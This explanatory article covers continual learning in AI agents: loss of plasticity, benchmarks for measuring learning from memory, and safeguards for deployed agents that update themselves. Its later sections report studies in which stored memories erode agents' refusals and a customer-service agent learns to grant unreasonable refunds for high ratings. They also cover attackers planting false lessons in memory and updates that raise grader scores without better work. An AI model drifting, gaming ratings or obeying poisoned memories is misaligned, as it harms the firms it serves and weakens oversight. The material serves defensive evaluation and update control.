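Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and earlier training has left the unit with w = 2 and b = −3. Then wx + b is never above −1, so the output is always zero. A small change to w or b leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent changes neither. The unit is "dead" and can't help with any later task that has the same inputs. If 400 of a layer's 1,000 units die, the network has to learn the next task with the other 600. Units can also become so similar that together they contribute little more than one would alone, and weights can grow so large that learning slows down.

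In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of picture. According to an earlier preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Every task was new, so the fall came from the network gradually becoming worse at learning, not from forgetting.

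Their remedy, **continual backpropagation**, adds one step to ordinary training:

1. Keep a running estimate of how useful each unit is, based on how active it is and how strongly it affects the next layer.
2. After each update, pick a very small fraction of the least useful units, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. Give those units fresh random input weights, and set their output weights to zero so that the reset adds nothing to the network's answers at first.

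At a rate of one unit in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units would replace one unit every ten steps. With this steady supply of fresh units, the network continued to learn well throughout the long series.

### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton goes further and says the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure catastrophic forgetting completely. The published method solves a different problem, which is that networks lose their ability to learn new tasks. In the two-weight model, both weights remained able to learn, and the model learned task B easily but still forgot task A. Replacing unused units wouldn't have helped because there weren't any.

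Resets could make some forgetting worse. Suppose a few units are useful only for the firm's annual accounts, and the estimate of a unit's usefulness shrinks by 1% for each step the unit is idle. After 1,000 idle steps, the estimate is about 0.004% of its original value. The units would then look useless and might be replaced before the next annual accounts are due.

However, Sutton referred to the ideas behind the algorithm, and those could also apply to forgetting. A measure of usefulness can identify which units to protect as well as which to replace. If new tasks could use fresh units, learning them would require less overwriting of old ones. The system would still have to recognise rare but important skills and handle units that several skills share. EWC failed in the second example for a similar reason, because it judged each weight separately when the task depended on the two together.

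The evidence from language models supports a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning, self-distillation and sparse memory can all greatly reduce forgetting in models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. But the tests taught at most four skills in sequence, and the one with 1,000 steps taught only trivia. Dohare and colleagues found that loss of plasticity built up over hundreds or thousands of tasks, so four would be too few to reveal it. "Totally curable" remains a prediction, because nobody has yet published a test in which a leading model learns hundreds of different skills in turn and keeps them all.

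## Measuring what an agent has learned from experience

Suppose the assistant, using its notes, handles 90% of December's invoices correctly. It may have learned a lot since June, or the underlying model may have been this good on its first day. Even a rise from 80% in June to 90% in December wouldn't prove that the assistant learned, because December's invoices may have been easier.

Such comparisons can also hide learning. In *Continual-ARC*, a November 2026 benchmark in which puzzles recur, models with no memory between puzzles did worse on return visits than on first visits, using 3 to 16 percentage points more of their allowance of hints and wrong answers. These models had nothing to forget, so the later puzzles were probably harder. An agent that learned a little between visits could therefore have seemed to get worse.

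### The memory-wiped control

The solution is to run the same agent twice on the same jobs in the same order. One copy keeps everything it saves, and the tester wipes the other's memory before each job. The firm might get these results:

| | June | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its memory | 80% | 90% |
| Memory wiped before each job | 80% | 84% |

Easier invoices then account for 4 points of the rise, and experience for the other 6.

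The wipe has to erase everything that could carry a lesson from one job to the next, including notes, saved skills, old conversations, temporary files and any changes to the weights. It shouldn't touch the ledger, which is part of the environment. Both copies should start each job with identical ledgers. Otherwise, one copy may do better only because its earlier entries were tidier.

Even small leaks of information from earlier conversations can affect the results. In the *Continual-ARC* experiments, one harness mistakenly continued an old conversation on 75 puzzles. In 29 of these cases, the old conversation was about the same kind of puzzle, and the agent solved 14 of those 29 without using any hints, about twice the usual rate.

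### Final average and backward transfer

Researchers who train networks on one task after another have long used a different set of scores, which *Continual-ARC* traces to work by David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato in 2017. The tester retests the earlier tasks after each round of training:

| | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on task 1 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
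| Score on task 2 | | 85 | 80 |
| Score on task 3 | | | 88 |

The **average final accuracy** is the mean of the last column, (60 + 80 + 88) ÷ 3 = 76. **Backward transfer** is the average change in each earlier task since the network finished training on it:

((60 − 90) + (80 − 85)) ÷ 2 = −17.5

A negative figure means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved earlier skills. The average can hide large differences between tasks, and here nearly all the forgetting is on task 1.

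Neither score measures how much the network learned. A network that scored 76 on all three tasks before any training, and never changed, would have the same final average and a backward transfer of zero, so it would look like the better continual learner. **Forward transfer** comes closer, since it measures how earlier training affects a task the network hasn't trained on yet. If an untrained network scores 40 on task 3 and one trained on tasks 1 and 2 scores 52, the forward transfer is 12 points.

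*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) proposed using these scores to test coding agents with memory switched on and off. Its designers predicted that memory would improve accuracy and reduce forgetting, but they published the proposal before finishing the experiments.

An agent that only adds notes can still forget. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that old and new notes interfere with each other when the agent searches them and fits the results into its context. If the assistant writes 200 notes about German invoices, its note about the printer may stop appearing in the search results. The assistant's score on the printer's invoices would then fall even though the note still exists, and backward transfer would measure that drop.

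These scores need clear boundaries between tasks and a fixed test for each one. The firm's work has neither, because invoices from the printer, the paper supplier and the software company arrive mixed together.

### Gain in Continual Learning Bench

The memory-wiped control works on a mixed stream. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built their main measure from it. For each job, the **gain** is the agent's score with its memory minus its score without it. To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

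normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) ÷ (maximum − average without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting sales and fixing software. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. For example, it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Even a stronger model can't predict these quirks, which helps to separate learning from ability.

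The table shows seven of the 12 systems tested. The baseline is GPT-5.4's score without memory, and the last column shows how far each system got from that baseline towards the maximum score when it used its memory.

| Model and form of memory | Normalised gain | Progress from memoryless GPT-5.4 to the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% |
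| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (retrieves ten saved memories) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (updates a playbook after each job) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% |

Sonnet with a notepad gained more than twice as much from experience as GPT-5.4 with a notepad, but scored lower. Someone choosing a system needs both the gain, which measures learning, and the last column, which measures the quality of the work.

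Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepads and for ACE, which also cost over three times as much to run as GPT-5.4 with its full history, but not for Mem0, whose gain was practically the same as the full history's with the same model.

A gain can also come from record-keeping alone. In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans and has to list every transmitter in the band, including the silent ones. A wiped agent can't list a transmitter that was active three scans ago and is silent now, however well it reads the current scan. The gain on this task therefore shows that the agent kept a list, but not that it got better at reading scans. The epidemiology task required the agent to work out how findings carry over from one study to another. Experts judged this pattern learnable, but no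 system made much use of it.

Asawa and colleagues also measure the gain on the first job after a change, such as the new table names, separately from the gain on later jobs. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first jobs. Most of what it had learned was useful only while conditions stayed the same.

Each sequence has only tens of jobs, and none of the systems updated its weights.

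### Tasks that share parts

A small gain may mean that the agent learns badly, or that the earlier jobs contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling what the tasks have in common. In its "compositional" streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while its "naive" streams don't guarantee this. For the firm, a compositional stream might have the assistant calculate an exchange difference, identify a bank fee, and then explain a payment that involves both. A naive stream might be three unrelated jobs.

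They measure the transfer gains of different kinds of memory on coding, research and reasoning tasks. Good and bad memory designs performed almost the same on the naive streams, but the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well agents picked up new material. Gains were often small on the naive streams and on tasks held back for testing, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. Researchers can therefore overlook a good memory system if they test it on unrelated tasks, or overlook the harm it does elsewhere if they test it only on related ones.

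*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates one cause of this harm, which is retrieving a skill for the wrong tasks. It tests an agent on software repairs over 12 rounds, with the same hidden tests throughout, and checks other families of tasks as well as the one the agent is currently learning. With everything else held constant, a skill that helped in its own family could raise or lower overall performance depending on which tasks the agent retrieved it for. Similarly, an assistant that has learned a procedure for German sales tax can make mistakes if it applies that procedure to a British invoice.

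### Returning puzzles in Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* uses Chollet's ARC grid puzzles to test for both recall and wider improvement. A program can generate new grids for the same rule, so the test can repeat a rule many times, but the agent can't reuse its old answers.

The main stream has 25 rules, and each appears eight times, with a different grid each time, for 200 puzzles in all. About four rules are active at once. A rule typically appears a few times, disappears for a while and returns, in one case after a gap of 141 puzzles. The agent sees a label that identifies each puzzle's rule, so it doesn't have to recognise the rule on its own.

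Feedback has a price. On each puzzle:

- A wrong answer costs 1, and the agent learns only that it was wrong. The eighth wrong answer ends the puzzle.
- A demonstration, which is another example of the rule, also costs 1. The agent can buy up to eight.
- An unsolved puzzle costs the full budget of 16.

An agent that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle has used 4 of its 16 points, or 25%. An agent that remembers the rule can solve the next puzzle without using any points. The score therefore measures how much feedback the agent still needs, which fits Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

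The **share learned**, L, compares the agent with a copy whose memory the tester wipes before each puzzle:

L = (budget used when wiped − budget used with memory) ÷ (budget used when wiped − budget used with perfect memory)

Perfect memory means paying the wiped agent's price the first time a rule appears and nothing after that. Suppose each rule appears three times and the wiped agent always uses 60% of its budget. Perfect memory would cost 60%, 0% and 0%, or 20% on average. If the real agent uses 48%, then

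L = (60 − 48) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.3

It has saved 30% of what memory could have saved. A negative L means that the memory did harm.

After the stream, the tester freezes the agent and gives it two tests of 100 puzzles. The first has new grids for the 25 familiar rules and measures memorisation. The second has 100 rules that were not in the stream and measures generalisation. Each result is the experienced agent's reduction in budget use as a fraction of what the wiped agent uses. If the wiped agent uses 40% of its budget and the experienced one uses 30%, the result is 0.25. A drop from 2% to 1% would give 0.5 despite saving only 1% of the budget, so the raw budget use is worth checking too.

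### Stored programs and trained weights

Most of the experiments used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent. The table gives the share saved on each test.

| What carries over between puzzles | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever the harness saves by default | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
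| Every demonstration already bought | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One checked program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Harness notes, with expert instructions on what to save | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen's weights, trained to copy GLM | 0.57 | 0.29 | | |

The default notes did worse than simply keeping the demonstrations. Stored programs saved a great deal on familiar rules and almost nothing on new ones, because a program that solves one puzzle rarely solves another. Only weight training clearly helped with both. (Two more complete runs, and many more attempts at the tests, put the savings of GLM's default notes at 0.25 on familiar rules and 0.08 on new ones.)

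The appendices explain why the default notes helped so little. GLM wrote down a rule in words for all 25 kinds of puzzle, but the harness displayed only six entries at the start of each puzzle, chosen without information about which puzzle was coming. GLM returned to a rule it had already recorded 154 times, and the right entry was displayed in only 40 of them. GLM used 10.6% of its budget when the right entry was displayed and 23.7% in the other 114 cases. In another harness, openclaw, a model wrote notes named after particular tasks when the researchers told it to save more, but it almost never opened them when those tasks returned.

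Poor retrieval can't explain the weak results on new rules. In one experiment, GLM played the whole stream with expert instructions and stored its programs and notes for Qwen. The researchers then put all 71 files, about 89,000 tokens, into every Qwen prompt. Qwen saved 0.64 on familiar rules, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 on new ones.

The team also gave GLM a set of 131 small functions from which the stream's rules are built, such as ones that shift an object. GLM rarely used them and saved nothing. When the team told GLM to build its own library of reusable parts, it mostly stored each complete solution as a single function.

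### The limits of the weight-training result

The weight training used DAgger, and the expert that corrected Qwen was GLM, a stronger model that also had the expert instructions. So the 0.57 and 0.29 show that a model can learn lasting, general skills from a better one, but they don't show that it can learn them from its own successes and failures. The team also tried policy gradient training and self-distillation, which don't need a stronger teacher, but neither succeeded. If a firm's assistant already uses the best model available, it has no stronger model to learn from, though the firm's bookkeeper could correct it on some jobs.

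Some of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles without the harness but only 18 with it, often because it failed to write its next action in a form the harness could read. The trained Qwen solved 47 to 52, well above both figures, so it had also learned something about the puzzles. An agent that performs badly with an empty memory can look like a fast learner because its baseline is low, so a tester should also run the model without its harness.

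Comparing notes with weights is fair on Qwen, where both had the same teacher. Comparing Qwen's trained weights with GLM's notes is less fair, because GLM had less room to improve. It already solved nearly every puzzle, and any agent has to buy at least one demonstration to discover a new rule.

The table's results also come from ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks, and harder puzzles might be harder to learn by copying. Larger models might write more useful notes. The published margins of error cover differences between puzzles but not between separate training runs. It is somewhat reassuring that weight training also worked when the agent served two or four users with different puzzles, with savings of 0.40 and 0.39 on new rules.

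A setup fault also kept some of prime-agent's built-in skills from loading, including one for reviewing its notes. The team repeated some runs with these skills working and found no difference beyond chance.

Despite these limits, this direct comparison of notes and weight updates is evidence that saved procedures alone do not make an agent better at unfamiliar work, at least for small models on abstract puzzles.

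### Job ladders in Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is much closer to the firm's work. It has 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments, or levels, in one job, for a total of 600 levels. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. Later levels build on earlier ones, for example by having the agent reuse a tool, a file or knowledge of the user's preferences. An evaluation agent checks the work against human-written criteria.

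The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures show that the exam is hard, but they say little about learning. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches and never improves. It will complete 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the ladders. It will pass this share of all the levels:

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) ÷ 5 = 46%

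An agent that learns nothing could therefore get almost the same two results, so the totals don't show whether the best system learned. It may have learned a good deal. If the later levels are harder, it would have had to improve just to keep its chances steady.

The exam also compares agents that get one attempt per level with agents that get feedback after a failure and can try once more. Feedback and a retry raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness, or about 32 levels out of 600. But this gain includes the benefit of having a second attempt, and one successful retry can also unlock further levels. To isolate the value of the feedback, a tester would need a third group that gets a second attempt without feedback. Correcting a report after someone has listed its faults also doesn't show that an agent would write a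 better report next month.

The exam's design allows a better test, because a tester can start an agent partway up a ladder and supply the files it needs. One copy could work through levels 1 to 3 and then attempt level 4 with its notes, while another starts at level 4 with the same files and an empty memory. If the first copy does better over many ladders, the difference comes from experience. Copies that fail an early level should stay in the comparison, because otherwise the experienced group will contain only the more successful attempts.

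### A protocol for an evaluator

The firm could test its assistant in about six steps:

1. List everything the assistant can change that will affect later jobs, such as notes, skills and weights. These are what the wipe has to remove.
2. Choose jobs that recur with new details, such as foreign invoices from different suppliers. Set aside some jobs of the same kinds and some of unfamiliar kinds for the final tests.
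3. Run one copy with its memory and one with its memory wiped before each job. Give both the same ledger, order, feedback and computing budget, and run them in the same week. In *Continual-ARC*, the provider changed how it served GLM partway through the experiments. With the old control, GLM's notes with expert instructions appeared to save 0.10 on new rules over three runs, but with controls from the same weeks, they saved 0.01.
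4. Add a simple alternative that just keeps past examples. If the assistant's elaborate notes can't beat it, they aren't worth maintaining. Run the bare model too, in case the wiped copy is unusually weak.
5. Freeze the assistant and test it on new jobs of familiar kinds, on unfamiliar kinds, and on skills it had before it started. Record the time and help it needed as well as the results. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, separately measures how earlier work changes an agent's starting point, its exploration and its final result.
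6. Compare the two copies job by job, and repeat the whole learning period if the budget allows.

For the last step, suppose the experienced copy gets 80 of 100 jobs right and the wiped copy gets 70. If 15 jobs went right only with memory and 5 only without it, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of √20, or about 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the split is 25 to 15, the same difference has a standard error of √40, or about 6.3, and the firm needs to test more jobs before it can say that the assistant has learned anything.

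## Checking and reversing changes in a deployed agent

Suppose the owner tests the assistant in May, approves it and puts it to work in June. By September it has written 60 notes and a developer has updated its weights twice, so the May results describe an earlier version than the one now keeping the firm's books. Comparing the assistant with a memory-wiped control can show whether it has become better at its job, but the owner also needs to know whether it still refuses to pay a suspicious invoice.

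### Evidence that agents drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found safety problems with all four. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software repairs three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The team then asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the summaries in its context and 54.4% with them, although its weights were the same. Telling it to treat memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

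In the weights experiment, language models trained on coding tasks they had set for themselves. Their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, though the team found nothing explicitly harmful in the training data. Extra safety training then raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the coding training.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent stayed safe for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had connected refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. (The team used only ten test questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain.)

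In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that stored experience only from harmless tasks. Even so, the agents carried out more harmful requests afterwards in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three benchmarks. On browser tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer context didn't cause the increase, because in a second version of the test GPT-4o carried out 51% with its memories but only 38% when the team replaced them with extra instructions of the same length.

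In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe did so mainly because the memories helped the agent format its actions correctly. In these cases, the agent had looked safe partly because it couldn't finish the task. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a saved skill could cause harm when the user asks for something harmless. Each of the 25 episodes included nine tasks with a harmful goal and ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

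Harmless experience can make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request, but agents mostly needed harmful experience before they did harm on an ordinary request. The second study ran all its combinations on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and stronger models might behave differently.

Updates can damage ordinary abilities too. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that changes to workflows, skill libraries, weights and memories all caused agents to lose old skills.

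### What people can read and undo

| | Weights | Notes and skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a change | The numbers mean little to a person, so the developer has to test their effects | The owner can read the text or program, but still has to test its effects |
| Undoing it | The developer restores an earlier copy, which also removes everything learned since | The owner can delete one lesson, along with anything the agent derived from it |
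| Keeping it to one user | Each user needs a separate model or add-on | Each user needs a separate, protected folder |

Suppose a July update teaches the assistant to spot odd invoices and an August update teaches it German sales tax. If July's training turns out to be harmful, the developer has to return to June's weights and repeat the August training. If the assistant had stored the July lesson as a note instead, the developer could remove it much more easily.

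Reading an agent's notes is useful, but it isn't enough to show that the agent is still safe. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe through memories that were harmless on their own, and the effect grew when the agents retrieved more of them at once.

Coding products give users different kinds of control. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Gemini CLI asks for approval before it applies an automatically extracted memory or skill, while Claude Code writes project memories that users can inspect and edit. GitHub Copilot checks a remembered fact before using it and retires facts that go unused. The survey warns that undoing a change means restoring search indexes and other dependent files as well as the visible note, because the assistant could otherwise keep finding a rule that the owner thinks is gone.

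### A procedure for updates

**Developers can decide in advance what an agent may change.** *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent whose software rewrites its prompts, usually once a week. The underlying model stays fixed during each round, and a prompt that breaks a business rule can't be chosen, however well it scores otherwise. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, also doesn't let the updating software weaken its own acceptance test. The firm could let its assistant write notes about suppliers but not change its own payment limit or the tests it has to pass.

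**A log should record the experience behind each update.** In *RegenHarness*, every proposed change comes with a record of the component it affects, the episodes that prompted it, the intended effect and the version to return to. If the bookkeeper later discovers that an email was fraudulent, a log like this shows every note that came from it.

**Updates need tests of old abilities and safety behaviour.** Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing the candidate version, then testing it on cases that weren't used to create it. The new version has to beat the current one on at least one chosen goal. On abilities the owner wants to protect, it also has to stay close to a fixed reference version, because small losses add up. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could lose 1 percentage point, ten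 updates could take an assistant from 95% to 85% without failing a check.

Lonkar also accounts for the possibility that an update may raise the grader's scores without improving the agent's work. For each new version, the usual grader and a more trusted procedure, such as human reviewers, both mark a separate set of cases to measure how far their marks differ. This is a mathematical proposal with a simulation, and nobody has yet tested it on a real agent.

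Operators can release a new version in stages. It can first work in "shadow", proposing entries while the old version keeps the ledger, and then handle a small share of the real work. LinkedIn tried new methods in low-traffic services first, and Lyft alternated between its old and new matching systems before introducing the new one everywhere. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, recommend something similar for air traffic control, where the system would work beside a human controller who can switch off each learned task separately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests stricter checks for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants, since slow releases also delay useful improvements.

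A firm needs an earlier version of its agent to return to, because tests let some bad updates through. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), the better settings of a system that screens updates improved performance by roughly 9–12%, with a harmful-update rate of 2.5–4.5%. If that rate applied to the updates the firm accepts, one or two in 50 would be harmful. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) deliberately introduces faulty robot skills to test both its screening and its ability to restore an earlier version. The firm could similarly plant a bad note and measure how long it takes to notice and remove it.

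Restoring an old version of the assistant doesn't recover money it has already paid out, so during the early stages of a release, the assistant should get the bookkeeper's approval before doing anything irreversible.

Behdin and colleagues instead want developers to treat the saved weights of a continual learner as evolving, not as a series of fixed releases. They argue that a fixed policy isn't safer, because it gets worse as the world changes. They also recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. If a system updates every few minutes, its developer can't fully test each update, so in practice they would test snapshots and limit what the system can do between tests.

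### How many test cases to use

Suppose the approved version handles 95% of cases correctly, and the owner wants to detect a fall to 90%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), with a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. If each version takes its own random set of cases, the approximate number per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

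The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 435.

Testing both versions on the same cases usually takes fewer cases than testing each on a different set. Only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. If 6% of all cases go from right to wrong under the new version and 1% go from wrong to right, about 220 cases are enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

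Small tests can mislead. In one of LinkedIn's offline experiments, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so the gain was two more correct answers. The live trial gives much stronger evidence. LinkedIn randomly assigned users to the old agent or the new system for two weeks, and the share of questions resolved without human staff was 9.0 percentage points higher with the new system. The new system also had better document search, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-updating.

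A change may have made an agent worse even if testing finds no drop in accuracy. If two versions tie on 220 cases, and each is right on eight that the other got wrong, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.6. Lonkar's proposal requires the loss at the lower end of such an interval to be smaller than the largest loss the owner will tolerate. Its bounds rely on very few assumptions, so they need many more cases. Measuring a difference to within 5 points takes about 2,400 paired cases, not counting any check on the grader.

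Testing more updates raises the chance of accepting a useless one. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Lonkar's method divides the permitted error among all the candidate updates, which makes each test stricter.

A test of average accuracy can miss rare harms. If the new version would pay 1% of fraudulent invoices, the owner needs about 300 fraudulent test cases for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The firm won't have that many of its own, so a developer would have to write most of them.

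### Tampering with stored memory

Some of the emails and documents the assistant learns from come from outsiders. If someone plants a false claim in one and the assistant saves it as a lesson, the lesson can keep affecting the assistant's behavior after the message is gone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research on this risk, where an attacker's influence persists without the attacker needing further access and can spread among agents.

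Warnings in the prompt seem to be a weak defence against misleading memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave nine models such memories and found that safety instructions offered limited protection, while actively correcting the memory worked better. Biased feedback from users made the problem worse over time.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a system has to check safety when it accepts an update and again when it uses the stored result. Mao and colleagues tested a defence of this kind that deletes or narrows unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill, ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent looks for one, and retires skills that have led to harm.

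| Defence | Harm in the new session | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety checks | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Safety checks that also protect useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Surprisingly, maintaining the library for usefulness alone (second row) achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in harm and also helped the agent finish more work. Adding the safety checks reduced harm further, but the agent completed considerably fewer tasks.

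The harness could also use the firm's log of where each note came from to require the bookkeeper's approval for any note that affects payments and came from an outside message. *Dynamic Agent Skills* recommends recording every addition, revision, merger, split and deletion in a skill library, because a harmful step can survive when an agent merges two skills into one.

### Learning from many users at once

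If one company supplies the assistant to a thousand firms, one firm's correction about a new bank format can help all the others. But sharing a note that a certain printing company gives a 12% discount to customers who threaten to leave would reveal what one firm had negotiated.

The risk is harder to check for when the shared lessons are stored in the model's weights. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. A model trained on many firms' ledgers might similarly reveal one firm's data to another.

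*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* mentions a method that shares skills between users without sharing the raw records. This removes the most obvious leak, but the skills themselves can contain private details, as the note about the printer does. A supplier could share only lessons that many firms had produced independently, but rare lessons would then be lost.

**Differential privacy** offers a formal guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any possible result of training,

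P(result with one firm's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1, including a firm's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Developers achieve this by limiting each firm's influence and adding random noise, which makes rare lessons harder to learn. The guarantee also has to cover all of a firm's records together, because protecting each invoice separately wouldn't hide a pattern that runs through hundreds of them.

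A customer may also ask the firm to erase its records. The owner can find and delete the notes about that customer, but removing the customer's influence from shared weights may mean retraining from an earlier copy. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the EU's AI law, shows that the law leaves the EU's general data protection rules in force, with a few stated exceptions.

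### Rules for systems that keep learning

That law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. An assistant that learns from a ledger full of its own mistakes has this kind of feedback loop. Article 43 requires that after a "substantial modification", the system undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

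These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An assistant that only reconciles accounts would probably fall outside this group, but one that decided which private customers could have credit might fall within it.

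The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices, called a **predetermined change control plan**. Its December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its scan-reading software on images from a new scanner, as long as accuracy stays above a stated level.

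Both schemes suit a system with one job, whose developer can list the likely changes. A general agent may learn something that nobody thought to list. A plan that let the assistant write notes about its work would permit almost anything, while one that listed every note in advance would leave it nothing to learn on the job. A provider could define the permitted changes by the tests they must pass and the permissions they can't alter, but it's unclear from the two articles whether such a broad description would count as determining the changes in advance.

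It is also unclear whether a new note modifies the system, since the notebook can count as part of the system or its environment. If an assistant approved for reconciling accounts teaches itself to screen job applicants, each note might pass its tests even though the assistant has moved into a high-risk use. The EU AI Act's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, rely on monitoring after release to catch risks from systems that continue to learn. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on that monitoring among the documents the European Commission must publish.
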